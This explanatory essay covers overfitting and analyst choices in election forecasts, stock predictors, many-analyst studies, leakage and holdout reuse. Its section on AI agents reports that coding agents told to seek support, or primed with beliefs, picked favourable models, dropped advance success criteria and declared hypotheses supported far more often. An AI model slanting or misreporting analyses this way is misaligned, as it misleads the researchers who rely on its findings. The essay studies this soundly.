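The inventors also tried a harder test than fitting all the elections at once. They went through the elections in order and used the earlier ones to predict the next, according to *Quantative Prediction of Presidential Elections* (Flinn, 1984), an online post by a former colleague of Keilis-Borok. They got 1908 wrong and could not make a prediction for 1912, but the rest were right. This is better evidence than a perfect fit, but they had apparently chosen the questions after seeing the later elections, and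 they already knew who had won when they judged things like a candidate's charisma.

Lichtman's model has also changed. In Mind Matters' *P-Hacking*, the economist Gary Smith points out that the 1981 version had 12 keys. Lichtman later dropped one about how long the incumbent party had been in power, added two about foreign and military affairs, and replaced one about the party's share of the previous vote with one about its seats in the House of Representatives. Smith regards these changes as p-hacking to improve the fit to past elections. They may also have been sensible improvements, but only later elections can test them.

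The forecasts Lichtman has made since 1984 are therefore the best test. Eight of the eleven were right by any standard, and the other three are in the table.

| Election | Lichtman's forecast | Won the popular vote | Won the presidency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Gore | Gore | Bush |
| 2016 | Trump | Clinton | Trump |
| 2024 | Harris | Trump | Trump |

An American candidate can win the national popular vote and still lose the presidency, because the Electoral College decides the winner state by state. Lichtman's record is nine out of eleven whether his keys are scored on the popular vote or on the presidency. It is ten out of eleven only if they are scored on the popular vote in 2000 and the presidency in 2016. Before 2024, scoring them this way turned one miss into a perfect record.

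Lichtman says he switched from predicting the popular vote to predicting who wins the presidency in 2016, because Democrats can now count on five or six million extra votes from California and New York that don't help them in the Electoral College. This is a good reason for a forecaster to change which outcome they predict, provided they announce the change before the election.

The evidence that he did so is weak. The Postrider's *Allan Lichtman is Famous for Correctly Predicting the 2016 Election* (2024) traces what he wrote at the time. He had already written in the 1990 and 1996 editions of his book that the keys tracked the popular vote, so he could fairly count 2000 as a success. But he wrote the same in the May 2016 edition and again that October in the article with his forecast, where he explicitly said he was not predicting the Electoral College count. In his favor, American University,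 where he teaches, describes his September 2016 forecast as a narrow Republican victory for the White House. The same account includes his warning that Trump "could defy all odds and lose", which would have made a miss easier to explain.

The 2016 forecast also depended on a key that turned out to be wrong. INFORMS reports that the keys favoured Clinton in midsummer, and that Lichtman switched his prediction to Trump when the third-party candidate Gary Johnson was polling above 10 per cent. Johnson received less than the 5 per cent of the vote at which a third party counts against the incumbents. INFORMS argues that, with that key corrected, the original model was right about the popular vote. But The Postrider points out that Lichtman had left another key undecided, on whether Clinton had faced a serious contest for the nomination, and counted it against her after the election. The keys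 could therefore support either result, depending on decisions made after the election.

Lichtman answers the charge of subjectivity by saying that he must judge each key the same way in every election, and that the keys then give a definite prediction that can fail. His prediction for 2024, that Trump would lose, was wrong. Smith, writing before that election, listed four keys that Lichtman had counted against the Democrats, two short of the six needed to predict a Trump victory. Three others required judgement. Lichtman decided that Biden had made a major change in national policy, that Biden's support for Ukraine was a major foreign success, and that Trump was not charismatic. If he had decided any two differently, he would have predicted Trump's victory.

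He still deserves credit for making his forecasts in public and in advance, often long before the vote. The Postrider, which is otherwise very critical, praises him for predicting that George H. W. Bush would win in 1988, when Bush was 16 points behind in the polls, and that Trump would win in 2016, when most commentators expected Clinton to win.

A coin is too easy a comparison, because some elections, such as Reagan's landslide in 1984, were never in much doubt. A coin would get at least nine out of eleven right only about 3 per cent of the time, but a forecaster with a 70 per cent chance of being right each time would do so about 31 per cent of the time. Smith notes that the polls did as well as Lichtman from 1984 to 2020, with nine out of ten, and suspects that they may have influenced how he judged the more subjective keys. That would not explain his 1988 prediction, which went against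 the polls.

One key does fairly well on its own. A rule that backs the sitting president if he is running, and the opposing party if he is not, picks the next president in eight of the eleven elections from 1984 to 2024. But this rule is easy to find now that the results are known, and it picks the popular-vote winner in only six. Eleven elections are too few to show whether the other twelve keys improve the predictions.

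### Stock returns

Researchers who predict stock returns have much more data. They look for a measure that indicates which shares will do better than others, such as a company's size or how much its share price has recently risen. To test a measure, they typically rank all the shares by it every month or year and calculate what an investor would have earned by buying the top fifth and betting against the bottom fifth. The average return on this imaginary portfolio over several decades is the evidence that the measure works.

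A researcher testing whether a measure predicts stock returns can compare the top and bottom tenths of stocks instead of fifths, start the sample in a different year, leave out banks, or weight a tiny company as heavily as a huge one. Many researchers have also searched the same historical prices, so a new measure may be the best of hundreds they have tried.

David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff examined 97 published predictors in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016). They divided each predictor's history into three periods and compared the average returns:

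- During the original study's sample, the returns were those that had persuaded researchers the predictor worked.
- Between the end of the sample and publication, they were 26 per cent lower.
- After publication, they were 58 per cent lower than in the original sample.

A portfolio that had earned 1 per cent a month in the original study would have earned about 0.74 per cent before publication and 0.42 per cent afterwards.

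Overfitting can explain the first drop, because the original researchers could not have tuned their choices to returns that had not happened yet. It can't easily explain why returns fell further after publication, since both later periods were new data. Publishing a prediction about shares can change the outcome, unlike publishing one about divorce. If investors read that a certain kind of share does well, they buy it, which raises the price, and later buyers earn less. McLean and Pontiff attribute the further drop of 32 percentage points to this kind of trading.

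They treat the 26 per cent as an upper limit on the effect of data mining, because some investors may have learned of a predictor from an early draft or a conference. They attribute the rest of the fall to investors trading on the predictors. This explanation has some support, because returns remained higher for portfolios of shares that are risky or expensive to trade, where investors would find it harder to exploit the predictor. They also found that the predictors with the highest original returns fell the most. This fits both explanations, because traders have most to gain from the strongest predictors, which are also the most likely to owe some of their strength to luck.

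A predictor that was pure noise would lose all its return on new data, so an average loss of 26 per cent suggests that most of the original effect was real, though some of the 97 predictors may have been worthless.

Later researchers disagreed about how many predictors hold up. Kewei Hou, Chen Xue and Lu Zhang tested 452 of them in *Replicating Anomalies* (2020) and found that 65 per cent were not significant at the usual level. They had reduced the influence of very small companies, which make up a large share of listed firms but a tiny share of the market's value. This is sensible for anyone who wants to invest large sums, but many of the original researchers had not done it.

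Andrew Chen and Tom Zimmermann stayed closer to the original methods in *Open Source Cross-Sectional Asset Pricing* (2022). Of 161 predictors that had been clearly significant in the original articles, 98 per cent were significant again. This is good evidence that the original calculations were correct, but much weaker evidence of predictive validity, because repeating an analysis on largely the same data also repeats any overfitting.

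Theis Jensen, Bryan Kelly and Lasse Heje Pedersen ran a better test in *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?* (2023), because they also used shares from other countries. They studied 153 predictors in 93 countries and concluded that most could be replicated and also worked outside the data in which researchers had discovered them. Share prices in different countries tend to move together, so these are not 93 independent tests. But most of the original researchers had chosen their measures using American data, so they could not have fitted them to chance patterns in other countries' data.

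## How much do conclusions depend on who analyses the data?

Two teams can carefully study much the same numbers and still disagree, as the researchers who retested stock-return predictors did. A reader of only one of their articles could not have known how much the answer depended on who did the analysis.

Many-analyst studies measure how much conclusions depend on the analyst. Several independent teams receive the same data set and question, each team analyses the data as it thinks best, and the organisers compare the answers. Because the data are the same, any differences come from the analysts.

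A many-analyst study shows what different researchers do with the same data, whereas the garden of forking paths, as Gelman and Loken describe it, concerns what one researcher would have done with different data. But a many-analyst study does show how far apart the defensible answers are, and therefore how much choosing among them after seeing the data could affect the result.

In the best-known early example, a 2018 study, 29 teams tested whether football referees give more red cards to players with dark skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and the other nine did not. In a 2020 study, 70 teams tested the same nine hypotheses on one set of brain scans, and no two analysed the scans in the same way. But critics could argue that the organisers picked questions on which analysts were especially likely to disagree.

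### A hundred studies reanalysed

*Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland, 2026) reports a project that tested ordinary published findings instead. The team selected 100 studies, each with one clear claim, from a random sample of articles published in 62 journals between 2009 and 2018. At least five analysts reanalysed each study. They received the original article and data, tested the claim by whatever method they thought best, and reported a single main result. The 457 analysts produced 504 reanalyses.

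To compare the results, Aczel and colleagues converted them where possible to Cohen's d, which expresses an effect in standard deviations. The table shows how often the reanalyses agreed with the original study.

| Measure of agreement | Reanalyses that agreed | Studies in which every reanalysis agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Effect size within 0.05 of the original | 34% | 5% |
| Effect size within 0.20 of the original | 57% | 23% |
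| Same conclusion | 74% | 34% |

A further 24 per cent of the reanalyses found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2 per cent found an effect in the opposite direction. Analysts therefore disagreed mostly about whether there was enough evidence for an effect, and very rarely about its direction.

The first row sets a strict standard. In an experiment with 100 people in each of two groups, the standard error of Cohen's d is about 0.14, so few researchers would care about a difference of 0.05. A difference of 0.20 is harder to dismiss, because the analysts all had the same data, so sampling error could not have caused it. Some of the disagreement may come from the conversion to Cohen's d, which relies on assumptions that do not suit every kind of analysis.

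In the last row, 74 per cent of reanalyses agreed with the original conclusion, and all five agreed in 34 per cent of studies. If every reanalysis had the same independent 74 per cent chance of agreeing, all five would agree in about 22 per cent of studies (0.74⁵). The actual figure is higher, so some claims hold up better under reanalysis than others. In 80 of the 100 studies, more than half of the reanalyses supported the original conclusion.

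The reanalyses also tended to find smaller effects. The mean effect fell by about a third, from 0.73 in the original studies to 0.49 in the reanalyses. The median fell less, from 0.43 to 0.35, so some very large original effects account for much of the difference in means.

Aczel and colleagues note that the original authors may have leaned towards large effects, the reanalysts towards small ones, or both. Selective publication could also produce such a gap, even if no individual author was biased. The project examined only claims that the original articles had supported with a significant result. If journals prefer significant results, the published analyses will tend to be those that happened to find strong effects, and a second analyst's choices will usually lead to weaker ones.

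The fall from 0.73 to 0.49 came from reanalysing the original participants' data, so any luck in who took part still favoured the original claim. The reanalyses did not test the findings on new people, in whom the effects could shrink further.

### Which findings held up better

Every reanalyst reached the original conclusion for nearly half of the experimental claims, but for fewer than a third of those from observational studies, in which researchers record what happens without assigning people to conditions. Aczel and colleagues suggest this is because experimenters have more control over how they collect data and fewer variables to choose from. An analyst can often just compare the averages of two randomly assigned groups, but has to decide what else to adjust for when comparing immigrants' neighbourhoods with others. The reanalysts still often disagreed about experiments.

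Analysts who rated their statistical skills highly got results that differed from the original as often as the other analysts did, although few rated themselves low. Other researchers reviewed a subset of the reanalyses and did not find that poor statistics explained the disagreement.

Larger samples did not bring the analysts closer together either. A larger sample reduces the effect of chance on each analysis, but it does not show which analysis is right. If one analyst adjusts for income and another does not, they are estimating slightly different things, and their results can differ even with a million cases.

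The project has several weaknesses, and they do not all point the same way:

- Five analysts are too few to show the full range of defensible results for any one study. A sixth might have disagreed with all of them.
- The analysts volunteered and chose studies that suited their expertise, so they may not be typical.
- They had read the original article, which may have drawn them towards its methods. This would make the findings look sturdier than they are.
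- Some may have wanted to find something new, which would have the opposite effect.
- The project left out studies whose data were unavailable or whose original results nobody could reproduce. The findings it left out were probably less reliable on average.

Some reanalysts may also have made worse choices than the original authors. The project cannot rule this out because it had no correct answer to compare the analyses with.

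### Spread and selection

Analysts can disagree without any of them being biased. Suppose the reasonable analyses of a data set give effects that average 0.30, with a standard deviation of 0.10. An analyst who picks one without regard to its result will typically miss the average by about 0.10, but is as likely to land above it as below. This spread makes the result less certain than a single analysis suggests.

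If an analyst tries ten of these analyses and reports the largest effect, the expected result is about 0.45, assuming that the analyses are independent and follow a normal curve. Selecting the largest effect biases the result upward, and the bias grows with the spread of the analyses. If their standard deviation were only 0.02, the largest of ten would average 0.33, and selection would hardly matter.

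Aczel and colleagues expect preregistration to shrink the gap between original and reanalysed effects, because it stops researchers from choosing an analysis for its result. But they expect it to do little about the spread of results across analysts, since two researchers could preregister different plans and get different answers.

Many-analyst studies can show that results differ between analysts. It is much harder to show that analysts favour choices that produce the results they want, because most of these studies record only what the analysts finally reported.

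### Immigration and the welfare state

Nate Breznau, Eike Mark Rinke and Alexander Wuttke ran a large project that offers a possible test, because the analysts reported their politics before seeing the data. Teams of researchers tested whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes such as pensions and unemployment benefits. Using international surveys from 1985 to 2016, they first reproduced an earlier study that had found no effect, then extended it as they saw fit.

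Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, analysed 1,253 models fitted by 158 researchers in 71 teams. Each model estimated how support for social programmes changes when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point. The estimates clustered around zero, but a tenth were minus 7 percentage points or lower and another tenth were plus 5 or higher.

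The organisers originally concluded that the researchers' characteristics did not explain these differences. Their statistical model compared teams with different views while holding the teams' analysis choices constant. Borjas and Breznau object that if researchers' views influence their results through those choices, comparing teams that made the same choices will not detect that influence.

Without that adjustment, the estimates differed in the direction one would expect if teams' views on immigration had biased their results. They averaged +1.4 percentage points for teams that favoured looser immigration laws, −0.8 for moderate teams and −1.9 for teams with at least one member who wanted tougher laws. Adjusting for the researchers' disciplines, skills and experience widened the gap between the two extremes from 3.3 to 8.5 points.

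Five choices accounted for about two thirds of the adjusted gap:

1. whether to combine the questions about different programmes into one score
2. whether to measure immigration as a stock (the share of residents born abroad) or a flow (net arrivals each year)
3. whether to use a multilevel model, which allows for differences between countries and years
4. whether to include every available country
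5. whether to include the 2016 survey

No single choice mattered much, but certain combinations of choices produced strongly positive or negative results, and teams with strong views were more likely to use those combinations. Other participants, who did not know whose work they were judging, also rated these teams' methods lower than those of moderate teams. The methods may have been worse, or only less conventional.

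Borjas and Breznau acknowledge the weaknesses of this evidence. Only nine teams counted as anti-immigration, and researchers' views were not randomly assigned. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the adjusted gap runs from about 2 to 15 points.

### The dispute over four teams

Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reproduced the published numbers but rejected the conclusion. They objected mainly to the adjustment for discipline, which compares teams only with others in the same category. Four teams, which had supplied 80 estimates that went against the hypothesis, were alone in their categories and so effectively dropped out. When Auspurg and Brüderl changed the categories so that these teams counted, the effect of ideology was no longer significant.

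In their comment, summarised in the blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, Auspurg and Brüderl also argue that researchers' views had no clear relationship with their results until Borjas and Breznau adjusted for discipline, and that the pair had not explained why discipline should have been hiding one. Auspurg and Brüderl then tried 84 versions of the analysis, and the effect of researchers' views was significant in only three: the original and two close variants.

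In their reply, *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) deny making a coding error and see no reason to change their conclusions. In their original article, they too had run many models, and ideology had a significant effect in 88 per cent of the 883, although they used a lenient significance threshold of 10 per cent.

Two pairs of experts analysed the same data and each tried many reasonable models. One pair found an effect in nearly all of its models, and the other found it in almost none. A result that depends on the four teams is weak evidence that ideology biases research, whether or not their treatment was an error. The wide spread among the teams' estimates is much better established, because it does not depend on how anyone classifies the researchers.

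It is also unclear which result a biased researcher would have wanted. A reader of the blog post points out that some libertarians favour immigration because they hope it will reduce support for welfare.

### AI agents with opposite beliefs

Human teams rarely record the analyses they tried and dropped, and nobody can assign them political views at random. Researchers can record dropped analyses and randomly assign views when they use AI agents, which are programs built on language models that write and run their own analysis code. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave each agent the immigration data and a description of the scientist it was meant to be. One scientist wanted much tougher immigration laws and believed that immigration undermines support for welfare, and the other held the opposite views. Both descriptions included the same instruction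 to analyse the data rigorously, and neither asked for a particular result.

Each agent worked in the following way:

1. It fitted ten different models and saved the results.
2. It reviewed those results, explained what it would change, and fitted ten more.
3. It repeated this until it had completed ten rounds and 100 models.
4. It chose one of the 100 as its main finding.

Miao and colleagues ran 20 agents with each set of beliefs. On average, the pro-immigration agents reported effects 2.0 percentage points more positive than the other agents did. Miao and colleagues calculated a gap of 2.8 points among 42 of the human teams, so the agents' gap was 72 per cent as large (using unrounded figures).

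That percentage is less meaningful than it looks because Miao and colleagues call the human gap ideological, but they sorted the 42 teams by how strongly they believed the hypothesis, not by their views on immigration law. A researcher can expect immigration to erode support for welfare and still want more immigration. The evidence for the agents' gap is stronger because the agents differed only in their instructions.

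The agents also disagreed after Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures among the countries and survey years, which removed any real connection with attitudes to welfare. A gap of 0.8 points remained, two fifths of the gap in the real data. The surveys cover about 152,000 people, but immigration differs only between countries and years, which gives about 107 combinations. With so few, many patterns can arise by chance, and agents with opposite beliefs reported different ones.

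The same thing happened with three other questions, on coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and body weight. For the last two, agents who believed in an effect reported larger effects than agents who doubted it.

### How the gap grew

In the first round, agents with opposite beliefs got nearly identical results. The gap between their results widened steadily over the ten rounds, as they used earlier results to decide what to try next. It widened further at the end, when they chose models that suited their beliefs better than the average tenth-round model did.

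The agents' notes show how this could happen without obvious cheating. After a simple first analysis, agents on both sides found small negative effects. An anti-immigration agent noted that the effects were consistently negative. A pro-immigration agent wrote that the analysis "likely suffers from cross-country confounds" and planned to adjust for differences between countries. The adjustment is legitimate, but only the agent whose side the result went against planned to make it. In Gelman's example of the joke answer, the researcher likewise looks closely only at the person who doesn't fit the theory.

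This adjustment would not usually have helped produce a positive result, because models that adjusted for stable differences between countries were somewhat more likely to give negative ones. The choice between using the stock of immigrants and the flow mattered much more. Models that used the stock tended to give negative results, while those that used the flow tended to give positive ones. The pro-immigration agents had about twice the odds of using the flow.

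The final reports gave little sign of this. An AI reviewer passed 137 of the 160 reports on the four questions (86 per cent), at about the same rate for both sides. Miao and colleagues also asked people with doctoral-level training in statistics to judge 40 of the analyses, three to each, and a majority passed 31 of them (78 per cent). These figures slightly overstate how sound the original analyses were, because another AI agent had repaired faulty statistics in the reports before the review. The human reviewers agreed only weakly with each other. They were judging whether an analysis was defensible, which it can be even if someone chose it for its result.

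An analysis by one of these agents took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68, so someone who wanted a particular answer could run dozens in an afternoon and keep the one that best supported it. The speed and low cost also make it practical to map the possible analyses and check where a published result falls among them. Miao and colleagues propose a statistic for this, which they call the m-value.

### When beliefs made little difference

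Other experiments found that telling an agent what to believe has much less effect. Miao and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which agents inflated their results when researchers explicitly pushed them to, but changed them only modestly when researchers framed the question differently.

*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) covers nearly 5,000 runs with four language models and three data sets, including the one on red cards. Telling agents that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible made only a modest difference to how often they supported it. Other agents were told to look for supporting analyses, in either mild or strong terms. Those given the strong instruction supported the hypothesis more often than those told it was implausible, by 34 to 66 percentage points depending on the data set.

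Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, provide the most direct comparison because they also used the immigration data. They ran each of two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, 20 times under each set of instructions. Telling the agents that they believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies changed some of their methods but had no detectable effect on their average estimates.

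When Claude Code was told to select the results that best fitted the hypothesis, its estimates hardly changed, but the share of runs that declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10 to 90 per cent. Without this instruction, about half of its plans stated in advance what would count as support, for example that at least four of six effects had to be negative and significant. With it, fewer plans contained such a rule, and the conclusions rarely mentioned one. In one run, the agent decided afterwards that 16 out of 18 effects in the predicted direction were enough.

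| Experiment | Agents given only a belief or framing | Agents told to look for support |
|---|---|---|
| Bertran and colleagues | Modest difference in support for the hypothesis | Support 34 to 66 points higher than among sceptical agents |
| Alizadeh and colleagues | No detectable change in average estimates | Support up from 10% to 90% for Claude Code, and from 15% to 25% for Codex |
| Miao and colleagues | Gap of 2.0 points, 72% of the human gap | Not tested |

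The experiments differed in ways that could explain the conflicting results. Miao and colleagues had their agents fit models in ten rounds. Before each round, they told the agents to "recall your perspective on this research question". They also told the agents to trust their own judgement about which findings were most credible. Alizadeh and colleagues had their agents write a plan first, and averaged the results of all the models instead of using one favourite model. They also compared agents that held a belief with agents that held none, which should produce a smaller gap than comparing agents with opposite beliefs.

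The most likely explanation is that a belief does little until an agent can act on its results. This fits the first round of Miao and colleagues' experiment, when the agents had their beliefs but had not yet seen any results, and the gap was close to zero. But the reminders may have mattered as much as the repeated rounds, and none of the three experiments tested the two separately.

The experiments also suggest that reviewers need to see how the final analysis was chosen, as well as the analysis itself. Miao and colleagues' reviewers saw only a summary of the chosen model, much like a reader of a published article. Bertran and colleagues' AI auditor read the complete record of each run and rejected 57 per cent of those with the strong instruction to find support, compared with 23 per cent of those with neutral instructions. Among the runs it approved, agents told to look for support still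 found it more often.

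## How does testing on held-out data work, and when does it fail?

Readers can judge a rule by how well it predicts outcomes for people whose data were not used to build it, even when they cannot tell how the analyst arrived at it.

### Training, validation and test data

Suppose a college has records of 1,000 former trainees and wants to predict who will quit. The standard procedure has five steps:

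1. Divide the people at random into 600 for training, 200 for validation and 200 for the final test. Put the test data away.
2. Build several candidate rules on the training data, with different questions, cutoffs and types of model.
3. Score the candidates on the validation data and pick the best. Repeat steps 2 and 3 as often as necessary.
4. Fix everything about the chosen rule, including its cutoff and what to do with people who skipped questions.
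5. Score the rule once on the test data and report the result, whatever it is.

The validation score cannot serve as the final result, because the best candidate probably won partly by luck. If 20 useless rules each had an even chance of being right about any trainee, the best would typically score about 57 per cent on 200 validation cases. Its score on the test data would be about 50 per cent.

The same thing happens if the modeller dislikes her test result, moves the cutoff and tests again. Her test data are now validation data, so she needs new people for the final test.

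### Cross-validation

With only 60 trainees, a three-way split would leave too few people in each part. In k-fold cross-validation, the modeller instead divides the trainees into k equal groups, builds a rule on all but one group, tests it on the group she left out, and repeats this until she has left out each group once. With five groups of 12, she builds each rule on 48 people, and each trainee gets a prediction from a rule built without that trainee's data.

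Cross-validation works well if she has only one way of building a rule. If she cross-validates ten ways of building it and reports the best score, that score is too high for the same reason the winning validation score is. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) credits this point to Varma and Simon (2006) and Cawley and Talbot (2010).

Nested cross-validation solves the problem by putting a second cross-validation inside each round. Here is the layout for five groups, A to E:

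| Round | Groups for choosing and building the rule | Inner rounds leave out | Final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B, C, D, E | B, then C, then D, then E | A |
| 2 | A, C, D, E | A, then C, then D, then E | B |
| 3 | A, B, D, E | A, then B, then D, then E | C |
| 4 | A, B, C, E | A, then B, then C, then E | D |
| 5 | A, B, C, D | A, then B, then C, then D | E |

In round 1, the modeller uses the four inner rounds to compare her ten methods without using group A. She picks the best method, fits it to all of B, C, D and E, and tests the resulting rule on A. Each of the five outer rounds takes 41 fits (ten methods in each of four inner rounds, plus the final fit), for a total of 205.

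In each round, she must repeat every choice that used the outcomes, including which questions and cutoff to use, to avoid the mistake in the early gene studies. She may well get a different cutoff in each of the five rounds, so the final score measures how well her procedure works. She then runs the procedure on all 60 people to get a single rule to use.

A computer can only repeat choices that someone has written down as instructions. If the modeller saw the answers and then dropped four questions because they looked badly worded, cross-validation cannot repeat that decision, and its score will still be too high.

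### Random splits, later periods and other places

A random split tests a rule on new people from the same source. It detects overfitting well, but the training and test data share whatever is peculiar to that source, such as the way one college records who has quit.

Testing on a later period also shows whether the relationship lasts. Lichtman's election forecasts since 1984 are such a test, as are the returns on stock-market predictors after publication. Anyone who makes claims about the future needs this kind of test, because a random split lets a model learn from 2015 data and then "predict" 2012.

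External validation tests whether a rule works at a site or in a population other than the one researchers used to build it. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, cite models that detected pneumonia in images from one hospital but did not generalise to images from another, because the hospitals produced their images slightly differently. Testing on randomly held-out images from the first hospital would not have revealed this problem.

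A poor result at a new hospital is harder to interpret than a poor result on a random split, because the original researchers may have overfitted their data or the two populations may differ. If the rule had already done well on held-out patients from the first hospital, a difference between the hospitals is the more likely explanation.

### Leakage

Splitting the data does not help if information gets across the split. Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish eight types of leakage:

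| Type of leakage | Example |
|---|---|
| No separate test data | Scoring a rule on the people used to build it |
| Preparing all the data together | Filling in missing answers with averages that include the test cases |
| Selecting predictors on all the data | Choosing genes before cross-validating |
| Duplicates | Having the same record in the training and test data |
| Illegitimate predictors | Predicting high blood pressure from the use of drugs that treat it |
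| Wrong order in time | Testing on years that come before some of the training data |
| Related cases | Putting images of the same patient in both the training and test data |
| Unrepresentative test cases | Leaving borderline cases out of a test of an autism model |

The last type is leakage only in a loose sense, since no information from the test data reaches the model. But it inflates the score in much the same way, and it resembles the modeller's decision to remove six people her rule had misclassified.

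Kapoor and Narayanan's 2023 survey found reviews that had identified leakage in 294 papers across 17 fields. Their running list, Princeton's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, included 648 papers in 30 fields when they last updated it in May 2024. The oldest entry, Heyman and Slep's 2001 article on predicting divorce, reviewed 15 studies, none of which had separate test data.

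*Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, a post about the list, suggests that the total is "a vast underestimate". This is plausible, because most fields have never had such a review. But the list cannot show what share of all studies have the problem, because reviewers tend to look where they expect errors. The share of reviewed papers affected also varies widely, from 156 of 171 in a review of legal research to 18 of 122 in one review of brain imaging. A count of papers also does not show how much the leakage changed their results.

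Kapoor and Narayanan looked for leakage in research on predicting civil wars. They found 12 papers that had used separate test data and shared their complete data and code. Four of these claimed that complex machine-learning models did much better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method, and only those four had leakage. One team had filled in missing values in the training and test data together, two had misused a data set whose gaps others had already filled, and one had used predictors that stood in for the outcome.

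After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models were no better than logistic regression in three of the papers. In the fourth, their advantage in AUC (the same measure as the C-statistic in the varicose vein study) fell from 0.14 to 0.01. Leakage inflated the simple models' scores too, but the complex models fit the false patterns better.

These errors were in the code and data, so nobody could have found them by reading the papers. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore propose that researchers answer 21 questions about how they kept their test data separate and why each predictor is legitimate. Researchers can answer wrongly, so reviewers still need the code to check the answers.

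### Small test sets

Even if the test data played no part in choosing the rule, the test can be too small to be informative. Suppose a rule predicts 40 of 50 test cases correctly, or 80 per cent. The standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50), or 5.7 percentage points, and the 95 per cent confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on each side, from 69 to 91 per cent. An exact method, which is more reliable for small samples, gives 66 to 90 per cent. At the same accuracy, the margin on each side shrinks from about 11 points with 50 cases to 5.5 with 200 and 2.5 with 1,000.

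Sensitivity is even less certain, because it depends only on the true cases. If ten of the 50 people quit and the rule detects eight of them, its sensitivity is also 80 per cent, but the exact interval runs from 44 to 97 per cent.

One of the civil war papers, by Blair and Sambanis, tested its proposed model on data with only 11 outbreaks of civil war. The model had an AUC of 0.85, but Kapoor and Narayanan calculated a confidence interval of 0.66 to 0.95, and the model was not significantly better than any of the four alternatives in the paper. Nine of the 12 papers did not report any significance test or measure of uncertainty when comparing models.

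A larger test set leaves fewer cases for building the rule. If the modeller sets aside 20 of her 60 trainees, she has about 13 quitters to learn from instead of 20. For a regression with ten weights, the extra error from fitting noise rises from about 17 to 25 per cent of the noise variance. With only 20 test cases, the margin of error around an accuracy of 60 per cent is still about 21 percentage points either way.

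Cross-validation makes better use of a small sample. She builds each of five rules on 48 people and tests it on the other 12, so all 60 are eventually used for testing. The margin of error falls to about 12 points, or slightly more in practice, because the five rules share most of their training data and so their errors are related. Bootstrapping, another form of resampling, also avoids setting anyone aside permanently.

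Resampling is therefore usually better than a single split for a few dozen to a few hundred cases, provided a computer can repeat all the modeller's choices. If she made some of them by eye, she needs people whose data she has not seen, even if there are only a few. Her second intake gave her 60 such people. Her rule was right for 60 per cent of them, with an interval from about 48 to 72 per cent, which was enough to show that the original 76 per cent was too high.

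### Using the same test data many times

Even a large test set loses its value if people keep using it to choose between models. Suppose 1,000 classifiers guess yes or no by tossing a coin, and someone scores them all on the same 1,000 test cases.

- Each classifier gets 500 cases right on average, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 15.8 cases. That is 1.58 percentage points.
- The highest of 1,000 independent values from a normal curve is, on average, 3.24 standard deviations above the mean.
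- The best classifier will therefore score about 50 + 3.24 × 1.58, or 55.1 per cent.

On new cases it would be right half the time. A larger test set reduces the problem, and with 10,000 cases the best score would be only about 51.6 per cent.

Someone who uses the scores to build a new classifier can inflate the test result much more. Suppose they reverse the answers of every classifier that scored below 50 per cent and then let all 1,000 vote on each case. The classifiers now get an average of only 51.3 per cent of the test cases right, but the majority vote gets 79 per cent right. The combined classifier is still useless on new cases. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt described an attack of this kind in 2015. It works even if the competitor never sees the test cases, because the scores alone provide enough information about them.

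### The reusable holdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed a way to limit what the scores reveal. The analyst can do anything with the training data, but can only reach the held-out data (the holdout) through a program called Thresholdout:

1. The analyst submits a rule and asks how accurate it is.
2. The program calculates the rule's accuracy on the training data and on the holdout.
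3. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 percentage points, it returns the training accuracy. The analyst learns only that the two figures are close.
4. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout accuracy plus a small random amount, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The program also adds random noise to the threshold so that the analyst cannot work out the exact holdout accuracy. With this noise, changing any one holdout case would hardly alter the chance of any particular answer, a property known as differential privacy. The analyst therefore cannot learn enough about individual cases to fit a rule to them.

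Dwork and colleagues proved that, with high probability, every answer will be close to the rule's true accuracy in the population if the holdout is large enough and the analyst does not submit too many overfitted rules. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, because only the overfitted rules count toward the limit.

A test of Thresholdout used 10,000 random variables unrelated to the outcome, with 10,000 training cases and 10,000 holdout cases. The analyst kept variables that correlated with the outcome in the same direction in both sets, then combined the 500 strongest. An ordinary holdout gave an accuracy of over 63 per cent, when the true accuracy was 50 per cent. Thresholdout prevented this overfitting, though its answers could be off by up to about 4 percentage points.

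The proof requires far more data than the experiment used. If an analyst wants 1,000 answers, all within 10 percentage points of the truth with 95 per cent confidence, and has a budget of ten, the theorem requires about 17 million holdout cases. Dwork and colleagues say the settings in the proof are not meant for direct use, and they chose looser ones for the experiment. The theorem also assumes that future cases come from the same population as the holdout.

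### Does reuse do harm in practice?

Machine-learning researchers have reused some public test sets, known as benchmarks, for years. To check the effect of this reuse, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for two image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

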